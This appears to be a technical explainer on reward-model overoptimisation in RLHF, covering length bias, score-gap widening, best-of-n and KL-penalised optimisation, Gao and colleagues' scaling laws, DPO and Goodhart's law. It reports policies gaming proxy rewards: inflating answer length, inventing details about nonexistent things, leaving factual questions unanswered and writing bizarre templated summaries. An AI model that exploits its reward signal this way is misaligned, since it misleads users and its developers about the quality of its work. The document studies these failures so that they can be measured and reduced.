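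If reward models' scores also drifted toward a constant on unfamiliar text, they would stop climbing once the text was odd enough. This might not help much. Bradley–Terry training does not favour any particular constant, so the constant could be higher or lower than the score of a good answer. A normalisation layer before the head would also restore a weakened signal to roughly its usual size, so the scores might not settle at a constant at all. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network. Text that a policy finds by optimising for high scores may resemble these inputs more than it resembles an ordinary Amazon review.

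### Length in trained reward models

Real preference data can look much like the worked example. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. The chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs. The model ordered 80.7% of pairs correctly when annotators had chosen the longer answer, but only 56.9% when they had chosen the shorter one. A second model, based on Gemma2-9B, got 80.9% and 47.6%, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

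Zhao and colleagues then fitted a flexible curve to the relation between length and score. The score rose almost in proportion to length up to 100 tokens, then the curve flattened and in places dipped slightly. This is evidence against a single linear relation, even within the dataset. It is weaker evidence about answers outside the dataset, because the curve was fitted only to answers in it. The curve also pools answers to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero point.

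Part of the relation between length and score is legitimate. Zhao and colleagues note that thorough explanations tend to be longer and that people often prefer them. But a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when they aren't more thorough.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and found correlations between score and answer length of 0.55 to 0.72. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy against each reward model. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from other improvements, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers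 were already close to the maximum length before training.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. The formula's reward peaked at a target of 156 tokens and fell for shorter or longer answers, much like the alternative curve in the worked example. Picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the formula did, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may themselves have favored longer answers.

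Balancing the data by length does not always remove the correlation between length and score. On WebGPT, balancing lowered it from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On the synthetic conversations, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. A reward model can evidently learn to favour long answers even when long and short ones win equally often, perhaps because other features that annotators liked are more common in long answers.

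Since then, developers of reward models have taken steps against length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write an incorrect answer, a correct one of similar length and a correct one more than twice as long. A reward model without length bias would prefer the short and long correct answers to the incorrect one equally often. An older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was the longer one. Several leading newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

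Errors can grow much less when the score falls with length than when it rises with length, because an answer can't have fewer than zero tokens. If the slope in the worked example were −0.405 per 100 tokens, cutting a 300-token answer to almost nothing would raise its score by about 1.2 points. With an upward slope, the score could keep rising as the answer got longer.

Fein and colleagues also looked for length in the models' hidden states. They subtracted the average hidden state for short correct answers from the average for long ones, then removed each answer's component along the resulting direction before applying the head. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, this cut the correlation between length and score in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. Much of that model's length bias therefore works as in the linear example, with h moving along one direction as answers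 get longer and the head multiplying that movement by a fixed number.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the material. One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, penalised long answers to the mathematics problems, but its scores on RewardBench 2 correlated positively with length (0.27). When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. That is far below the figures from 2023, although the two teams calculated their figures differently.

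Surface features other than length can also outweigh correctness. When Fein and colleagues opened the correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Agreement with the user was harder to isolate. Removing a single direction for it made the models less likely to favour a user's wrong answers, but also less likely to favour the right ones. A single linear direction describes features like this less well than it describes length.

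Policies still find and exploit features that raise the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way policies get high scores without better answers. In one experiment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and length kept growing throughout training. A modified method that adjusted the reward for length improved quality as much or more with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the policy had not needed the extra text to improve.

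## Why does training widen score gaps that are already correct?

Suppose a reward model correctly scores the Rayleigh answer 2 points above the vague one. Training still widens the gap because the loss on the pair, −log σ(margin), falls toward zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. The size of the loss's slope, σ(−margin), determines how strongly training widens the gap. It equals the probability the model assigns to the annotator preferring the other answer, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. The slope gets smaller as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero or changes sign.

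Training on a single pair would widen its score gap more and more slowly. If the gap could grow freely, at a speed equal to the slope of the loss, going from 0 to 2 would take 8.4 units of time, from 2 to 5 another 144, and from 5 to 10 about 21,900. But all pairs share one network, so a change that widens thousands of correct gaps at once can noticeably lower the total loss even if each pair contributes little.

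The simplest way to widen the gaps is to multiply every score by a constant c greater than 1. If every training pair is already in the right order, this always lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimise it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for losses that use graded labels such as "slightly better", and the same argument works for the plain loss. Wrongly ordered pairs limit the scaling, because their loss grows roughly in proportion to c. If 90% of pairs had a margin of 1 and the other 10% a margin of −1, the loss would be lowest when c is about 2.2. A network that memorises more training labels, including mistaken ones, has fewer wrongly ordered pairs, so larger scores minimise its loss.

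Multiplying all scores by the same positive constant doesn't change the reward model's accuracy or which answer best-of-n selects. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient, β, by that constant. Doubling the scores therefore halves the relative weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and it also doubles the errors in the scores.

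Afsharrad and colleagues show how large such mistakes can be. They trained a plain Bradley–Terry model with eight passes over a dataset of human preferences, then tested it on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs. It put 433 pairs in the wrong order, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. A margin of 3.8 means the model gave the wrong answer a 98% chance of being preferred. A model trained on graded labels, with a penalty that kept the scale of its scores from growing, made 282 errors, by 0.5 points on average and at most about 2.5. Part of the drop in margins may reflect the smaller scale, which also shrinks the margins on correctly ordered pairs.

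Some reinforcement learning algorithms remove the overall scale of the scores by subtracting the average score of a group of answers and dividing by the standard deviation, but an answer with an unusually high score still produces an outsized update. *SoliReward* (2025) compared two similarly accurate reward models for generated video. The one that also allowed for ties produced less extreme updates for its top-ranked samples, and training against it gave better results.

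### Where the gap grows inside the network

Hong and colleagues traced the widening to particular parts of the reward model. They start by writing the score as a product of three factors:

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the head w and the last hidden state h. The margin between a chosen and a rejected answer has the same form, with the difference between the two hidden states in place of h.

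The length of the head hardly changes. Its random starting values give it a length of about 1, and one training pair pushes on it with a force of

σ(−margin) · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖.

Early in training the second factor is small, because a pretrained language model places most texts in a similar region. Later the hidden states move apart, but by then the first factor has shrunk. Hong and colleagues trained four models with four random seeds each, and the head's length stayed close to 1 in every run. The short training probably also helped keep it there, since 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 make only 400 updates, and the learning rate was a few millionths.

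A wider margin must therefore come from the two hidden states being further apart, or from their difference being more closely aligned with w. In the two models with plotted distances, the average distance rose steadily during training. The distribution also became more skewed to the right, with a few pairs much further apart than the rest.

Hong and colleagues argue that this growth makes the lengths of the hidden states vary too much, and that this variation is the main source of errors on unfamiliar text. But the lengths they plot vary little, from about 174 to 186 in a Qwen model and from about 91 to 93 in a Llama model. At a fixed angle, moving from 174 to 186 changes a score by only 7%. Most of the difference between high and low scores must come from the angle, so the spread in lengths may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

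### New prompts and new writers

To see where reward models fail, Hong and colleagues built four tests. They took the training answers from 17 language models and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. The first test used other answers to the training prompts from the same models. The second used new prompts, the third used answers from four new models, and the fourth combined new prompts with new models.

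They scored the first test by accuracy and the others by Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The results below are for reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training loss | Familiar prompts and writers (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New writers (τ) | Both new (τ) |
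|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| With batch penalty | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |
| Hinge | 84.9% | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Normalised | 82.7% | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Extra push apart | 84.5% | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |

The plain model ordered about 85% of pairs correctly on new prompts (τ = 0.705), the same as on familiar ones. When the answers to new prompts also came from unfamiliar models, it ordered about 79% correctly (τ = 0.587), so almost all of the loss came from the change in answering models.

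This fits the idea that reward models err on answers unlike their training data, but the new answers may also have been harder to rank. The 17 original models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems such as Pythia-12B. The four new ones were all small chat models, so their answers may have been closer in quality.

### A penalty on the batch total

The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the loss:

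λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They explain that it restrains outliers, because each answer feels a pull in proportion to its own score. That would be true of a penalty on each squared score. The derivative of the squared average is the same for every answer in the batch, so this penalty pushes all the scores up or down together. If every chosen answer scored 10 and every rejected one −10, the penalty would be zero.

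The penalty weakly restrains each prompt's free constant c(x). Over random batches, the expected penalty equals the square of the overall average score, plus the variance of the pairs' midpoints divided by the number of pairs in a batch, and each pair's midpoint includes its prompt's c(x). The penalty affects margins only indirectly, through the model weights that all answers share.

Hong and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a larger preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, which sorts its pairs by difficulty.

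| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Without the penalty, the model did slightly worse than chance on hard pairs, which suggests that some cue favoured the wrong answer. Relying less on that cue would improve accuracy on hard pairs and reduce it on easy pairs, where the cue presumably favours the right answer. The unpenalised model was published by another team, so other differences in training could have affected the results in the first row. Those differences do not affect the trend across the three penalised models.

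The penalised model used for reinforcement learning had λ = 0.001, the setting that scored 52.1% on hard pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions, the policy trained against this model wrote answers with an average length of 1,337, 39% shorter than the 2,180 average for the policy trained against the unpenalised model. Its length-adjusted win rate was slightly higher, at 9.0% compared with 8.4%.

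### Does the widening cause the errors?

The other losses in the first table partly test whether wide gaps cause errors. One of them also pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which should make the model worse if wide gaps cause errors. It did so in all four tests for each of the four base models whose results Hong and colleagues report. However, annotators only judged which answer in a pair was better, so this loss may also push the scores of perfectly good answers below zero.

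The hinge loss is a more direct test, because it stops widening a score gap once the gap reaches a fixed size. On answers from new writers, it did slightly better than the plain loss for both Llama models and slightly worse for both Qwen models. Stopping the widening was evidently not enough to improve results consistently.

Explicit normalisation did worst. This loss divides the margin by √(r(chosen)² + r(rejected)²), so scaling up the scores doesn't lower it. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information and that restraining it softly works better than removing it. The loss may also have done badly because the normalised margin can't exceed √2, which stops the model from predicting any preference with more than about 80% confidence.

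The batch penalty gave the best results on unfamiliar answers for all four base models, but it did little to reduce the drop caused by new writers. With it, τ still fell from 0.720 to 0.611 on new prompts. Other teams have also found little benefit. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, tried it on a smaller model and got an average RewardBench accuracy of 72.23%, against 72.25% for the plain loss. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty for a reward model that handles images and text, and left it out of the final recipe.

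None of these benchmarks contains answers like those a policy produces when it is optimized for high scores. The penalty also applies only to training answers. A text that repeats "Rayleigh scattering" forty times never appears among them, so the penalty can change its score only indirectly.

### Pairs that are far apart

Xie and colleagues use the same expression for the force on the head to identify a different problem. The force depends on the distance between the two hidden states as well as on how wrong the model is. Suppose two pieces of code differ by a single bug. Their hidden states are 2 units apart, and the model scores the faulty one 1 point higher. The force is 0.73 × 2, or about 1.5. In another pair, one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. Their hidden states are 30 units apart, and the model already scores the better answer 2 points higher. The force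 is 0.12 × 30, or about 3.6, which is more than twice the force on the pair that needs correcting.

The NormBT method divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two answers' hidden states and multiplies it by a running average of that distance. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 73.6%, and accuracy on reasoning questions from 75.4% to 80.7%. The clearest gains were on pairs with similar hidden states. It also improved best-of-n selection from up to 402 candidate answers per prompt, as measured by a gold reward model.

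NormBT changes which gaps training widens fastest, but it doesn't limit how wide they can get. Xie and colleagues also tested label smoothing, which does. It treats each recorded choice as slightly uncertain, so the loss is lowest at a finite margin. If every choice were treated as 95% certain, for example, the best margin would be 2.9. Label smoothing lowered the Gemma model's average accuracy to 70.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that it weakens every update, including the already weak updates for similar pairs. Combining it with NormBT brought accuracy back up to 73.5%, so limiting margins doesn't have to lower accuracy.

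### A loss that pushes back

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) derives a finite best margin from a Bayesian argument. Its reward model reads some example comparisons before scoring an answer, and gives each answer a utility and a confidence. For any pair, these numbers define a probability distribution over how often people would prefer the first answer. The mean of the distribution is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, calculated from the utilities. The loss rewards the model for predicting the recorded choice and penalises that distribution's KL divergence from a uniform one, in which every preference rate is equally likely.

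They prove that the loss on a single pair has exactly one minimum, where the margin between the utilities is

log(1 + 1/λ),

with λ again the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the best margin is log 11, or 2.4, and the best predicted probability is 92%. The result is the same as if the model had seen the chosen answer win 11 times and lose once. Past that margin, training pushes the two answers back together. In one version λ shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the limit rises. With λ = 0.1 divided among eight examples, it is 4.4.

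The penalty improved calibration in one test, in which Hong, Tang and Wang reversed some of the example preferences and checked whether the model's choices shifted in proportion. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the penalty and 0.14 with a fixed penalty.

The theorem gives the best margin for one training pair whose outputs the model can set freely. It places no limit on the score of an answer that training never compared, so the paper goes too far in describing it as a guarantee against over-optimisation. A feature such as length can still add to the utility beyond the range of the data, even if the gap between every training pair is exactly right. For reinforcement learning, the paper also multiplies the utility by a function of the confidence, which has no upper limit of its own. The policy learns to maximise this product, which the theorem does not bound.

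## How does optimisation carry a policy outside the data?

A reward model that overrates answers unlike its training data does little harm as long as the policy doesn't produce any. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour the highest-scoring answers, so they make overrated answers more common. The reward model's own scores therefore cause a covariate shift in the answers it scores.

An ordinary shift in the data happens for reasons unrelated to the scores. If a chatbot gains users who ask about tax law, the reward model may score some answers to their questions too high and others too low, but these errors did not cause the shift. When a policy maximises the score, the errors help determine which answers appear. Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally good, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. A random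 answer has an average error of zero, but the highest-scoring of 16 answers is overrated by 1.77 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 3.24.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward model can also be badly wrong about answers close to the reference policy's usual ones, and that a small change to the policy can then be enough to concentrate probability on them.

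### The best policy for a given score

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to maximise

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. To see why Zhao's formula gives the best policy, write it as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log (π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

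β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Statisticians call this reweighting "exponential tilting".

If the score r is the true quality q plus an error ε, the factor e^(r/β) is the product of e^(q/β) and e^(ε/β). The weight of an answer therefore grows exponentially with the error in its score. Suppose β is 0.1, every answer deserves a score of 0, and the reference policy writes one particular answer once in a million tries. If the reward model mistakenly gives that answer 1.4 and scores the others correctly, the best policy writes it 55% of the time.

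*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect with three answers that the reference policy produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third a score of 1.2. The best policy then changes with β as follows.

| β | Share of the overrated answer | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
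|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 1.02 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.05 | 94% | 1.18 | 0.43 | 3.51 |

Quality improves at first because the policy is mostly shifting from the second answer to the first. Later the policy shifts from the first answer to the third, and quality drops well below its starting level. In general, as β falls, a tilted policy's average quality rises as long as score and quality are positively correlated across its own answers, and falls once the correlation is negative. In this example, the correlation across the reference policy's answers is 0.75, and the later decline can't be predicted from that figure.

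### How far best-of-n moves

Best-of-n has no β, but its distance from the original model has a simple formula. Rank the model's possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one random answer has a uniformly distributed rank u. The best of n answers then has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log (n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, it comes to

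KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if no two answers tie. Otherwise it is an upper limit, according to a proof Wahi cites. The last column of the table below covers an answer that scores higher than all others but that the model writes only once in 10,000 tries.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | Chance of returning the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
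| 16 | 1.84 | 16 times | 0.16% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 256 times | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 times | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 times | 99.8% |

The formula has no term for the reward model. Selecting with a perfect reward model moves the output as far as selecting with a useless one, so KL divergence measures how much the answers have changed, not whether they have improved.

### When accuracy on the data carries over

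The third column is an example of a density ratio, which is an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability in the training data. If p is the distribution of training answers, then

average error under π ≤ largest value of π(y)/p(y) × average error under p.

Error here means the absolute error in the score after the prompt's free constant is set. The inequality holds because the policy's average error equals the average error on the data when each answer is weighted by its ratio. Suppose the average error on the data is 0.1 points, and the training answers came from the same model that best-of-n samples. The average error of the selected answers is then at most 1.6 points for n = 16 and at most 100 points for n = 1,000. The second bound is useless if scores range over only a few points.

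Reinforcement learning can produce much larger ratios. For the tilted policy, the ratio to the reference policy can be as large as e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the highest score and the reference policy's average score. With a gap of 2 points and β at 0.1, this is about 485 million. If an answer has zero probability under the data distribution, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability, but a probability of 10^−40 makes the bound just as useless.

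The bound describes a worst case, in which all the error falls on the answers whose probability has grown most. An ordinary distribution shift would come close to this only by chance. Optimisation moves the policy towards it by raising the probability of the highest-scoring answers most, and these often include answers whose scores are far too high.

Density ratios also allow a partial correction. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to old training pairs that resemble the current policy's answers. This improves the reward model's accuracy on those answers without new labels, but reweighting can't help with answers that no training pair resembles. The paper also shows that the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data.

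### Summaries that got worse

In an early demonstration with human judges, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked annotators to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators liked them less and less even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences.

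At a KL divergence of about 250 nats, the policy's summaries followed a bizarre template. The summary of a man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with a string of question marks, misspelt complaints and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent had nearly the same wording. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, which the reward model scored correctly, but they also contained a great deal that it scored too highly.

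### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which made it affordable to measure quality at every stage. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

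As optimisation increased, the gold reward typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes how quickly answers improve at the start, and b how much the reward model's errors later reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold reward would peak at d = 2 (4 nats, or an n of about 150) and return to zero at d = 4 (16 nats). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly.

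Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Neither formula fit the proxy reward satisfactorily.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the square root. If the true rewards of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K nats from it can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, which gives a limit of 3.44σ. With a perfect reward model it would gain 3.24σ, so best-of-n comes close to the largest gain possible for a given KL divergence.

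Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to overoptimise them, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two looked more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

They also varied the size of each part of the system:

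- Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and b fell smoothly as they grew.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped. Using the same data four times didn't, whereas four times as much data did.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold reward.

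A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had similar gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

They also used their formula to estimate how much periodically retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would help. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, dividing the training into k rounds increases the final gold reward by b·d·log k. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes later experiments with the same pattern, in which retraining slowed overoptimisation but each round helped less than the last.

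All these results measure agreement with another reward model, the gold model. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture and may have shared some errors, which the comparison would not detect. It would also not detect any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### What newer experiments have changed

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with much newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the gold reward at the best n up to 8,192. This gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a relation that Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm did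 almost as well at 99.0%, but direct proportionality explained only 57%.

Their theory gives the largest possible gain as

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The theory explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so an answer that nobody compared is average in expectation. A real reward model extrapolates to such answers and may give high scores to ones much worse than average.

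In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ran summarisation experiments with Pythia, a family of small language models. Standard reinforcement learning raised the gold reward until the KL divergence reached about 100 nats. After that, the gold reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. The proxy's accuracy in ordering the current policy's own answers also dropped towards 50% as the KL divergence grew.

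The effect of standard training varied widely between experiments. On general instructions, it lowered the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against human-written answers from 37.8% to 26.9%. On summaries, it raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter version from 35.6% to 89.9%. When the reward model was trained on more than about a million pairs, it overfitted and the resulting policies got worse.

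In another recent experiment, the gold reward mostly levelled off, ending no more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxies from both families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations, they found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the small drop in gold reward to the KL penalty, and the drop was larger in a run with a weaker penalty.

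Two differences may explain why Ono and colleagues saw a collapse and Wang and colleagues a plateau. The Pythia runs lasted 2,000 steps and the others 600. The β coefficients are also comparable only if the scores have the same scale. Wahi adds that, depending on where the reward model's errors lie, true quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

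The experiments of Wang and colleagues also show that a policy moves towards the kind of answer its proxy scores highly. They asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about laws, novels and companies that don't exist. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. Policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent things 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of the ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

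Both proxies scored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion about the same as other answers, even though the gold reward was much lower for them. An error of this kind does not increase the reward for giving the bad answer more often, so the policies' tendency to go along with wrong suggestions barely changed.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the formula for the tilted policy. Rearranged, it gives the score for which a policy π would be the best one:

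r(y) = β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the margin. DPO puts the remaining term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy to predict the annotators' choices. The policy acts as its own reward model and generates no answers during training.

DPO cannot search for high scores, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same pattern of overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different losses, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, most models did best a quarter of the way through one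 pass over the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did their formula for best-of-n, which is quadratic in d.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which doesn't determine how often the policy writes answers nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and annotators have preferred A to B once and B to A once. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability. The policy could therefore write A and B 50% of the time each, or 1% each and C, which nobody compared, the other 98%. A separate reward model would give C an arbitrary score that a policy might later exploit, whereas in DPO the policy's probability of writing C is itself arbitrary.

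In a small simulation with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data. In the summarisation experiments, win rates improved as the probability of the preferred answers began to fall, and dropped only when it had fallen further, so a fall is not harmful in itself.

Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes when they found that policy size made little difference. The results may also be compatible, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand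 more optimisation.

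## Is this an extremal Goodhart effect?

Researchers often explain overoptimization with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those where the relation between proxy and goal was observed, and the relation no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different goals, like the people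 in a story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

Extremal Goodhart seems to describe off-support errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains reward hacking in these terms: strong optimisation moves the policy into regions with little training data, where superficial features dominate the score. But some kinds of noise can also make the gold reward rise and then fall, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which effect is at work.

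### Noise and curvature in numbers

Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the proxy is their sum. Half of the proxy's variance comes from the goal, so the expected goal is half the proxy value. An answer with a proxy value of 4 has an expected goal of 2, and one with a proxy value of 6 has an expected goal of 3, compared with 0 for a random answer. With this kind of error, selecting for a higher proxy value always raises the expected goal.

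Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal Goodhart effect with a formula that leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed range. Suppose the goal is x − 0.1x², where x is a feature that lies between 0 and 1 in the data. The line 0.9x is within 0.025 of the goal throughout that range, so it is an excellent proxy there.

| Proxy value | Expected goal, proxy with independent noise | Goal, straight-line proxy |
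|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 13.5 | 6.75 | −7.50 |

The straight line is the better proxy within the data and is still slightly better at 4.5, far outside the data, but by 9 all the gain from selection is gone.

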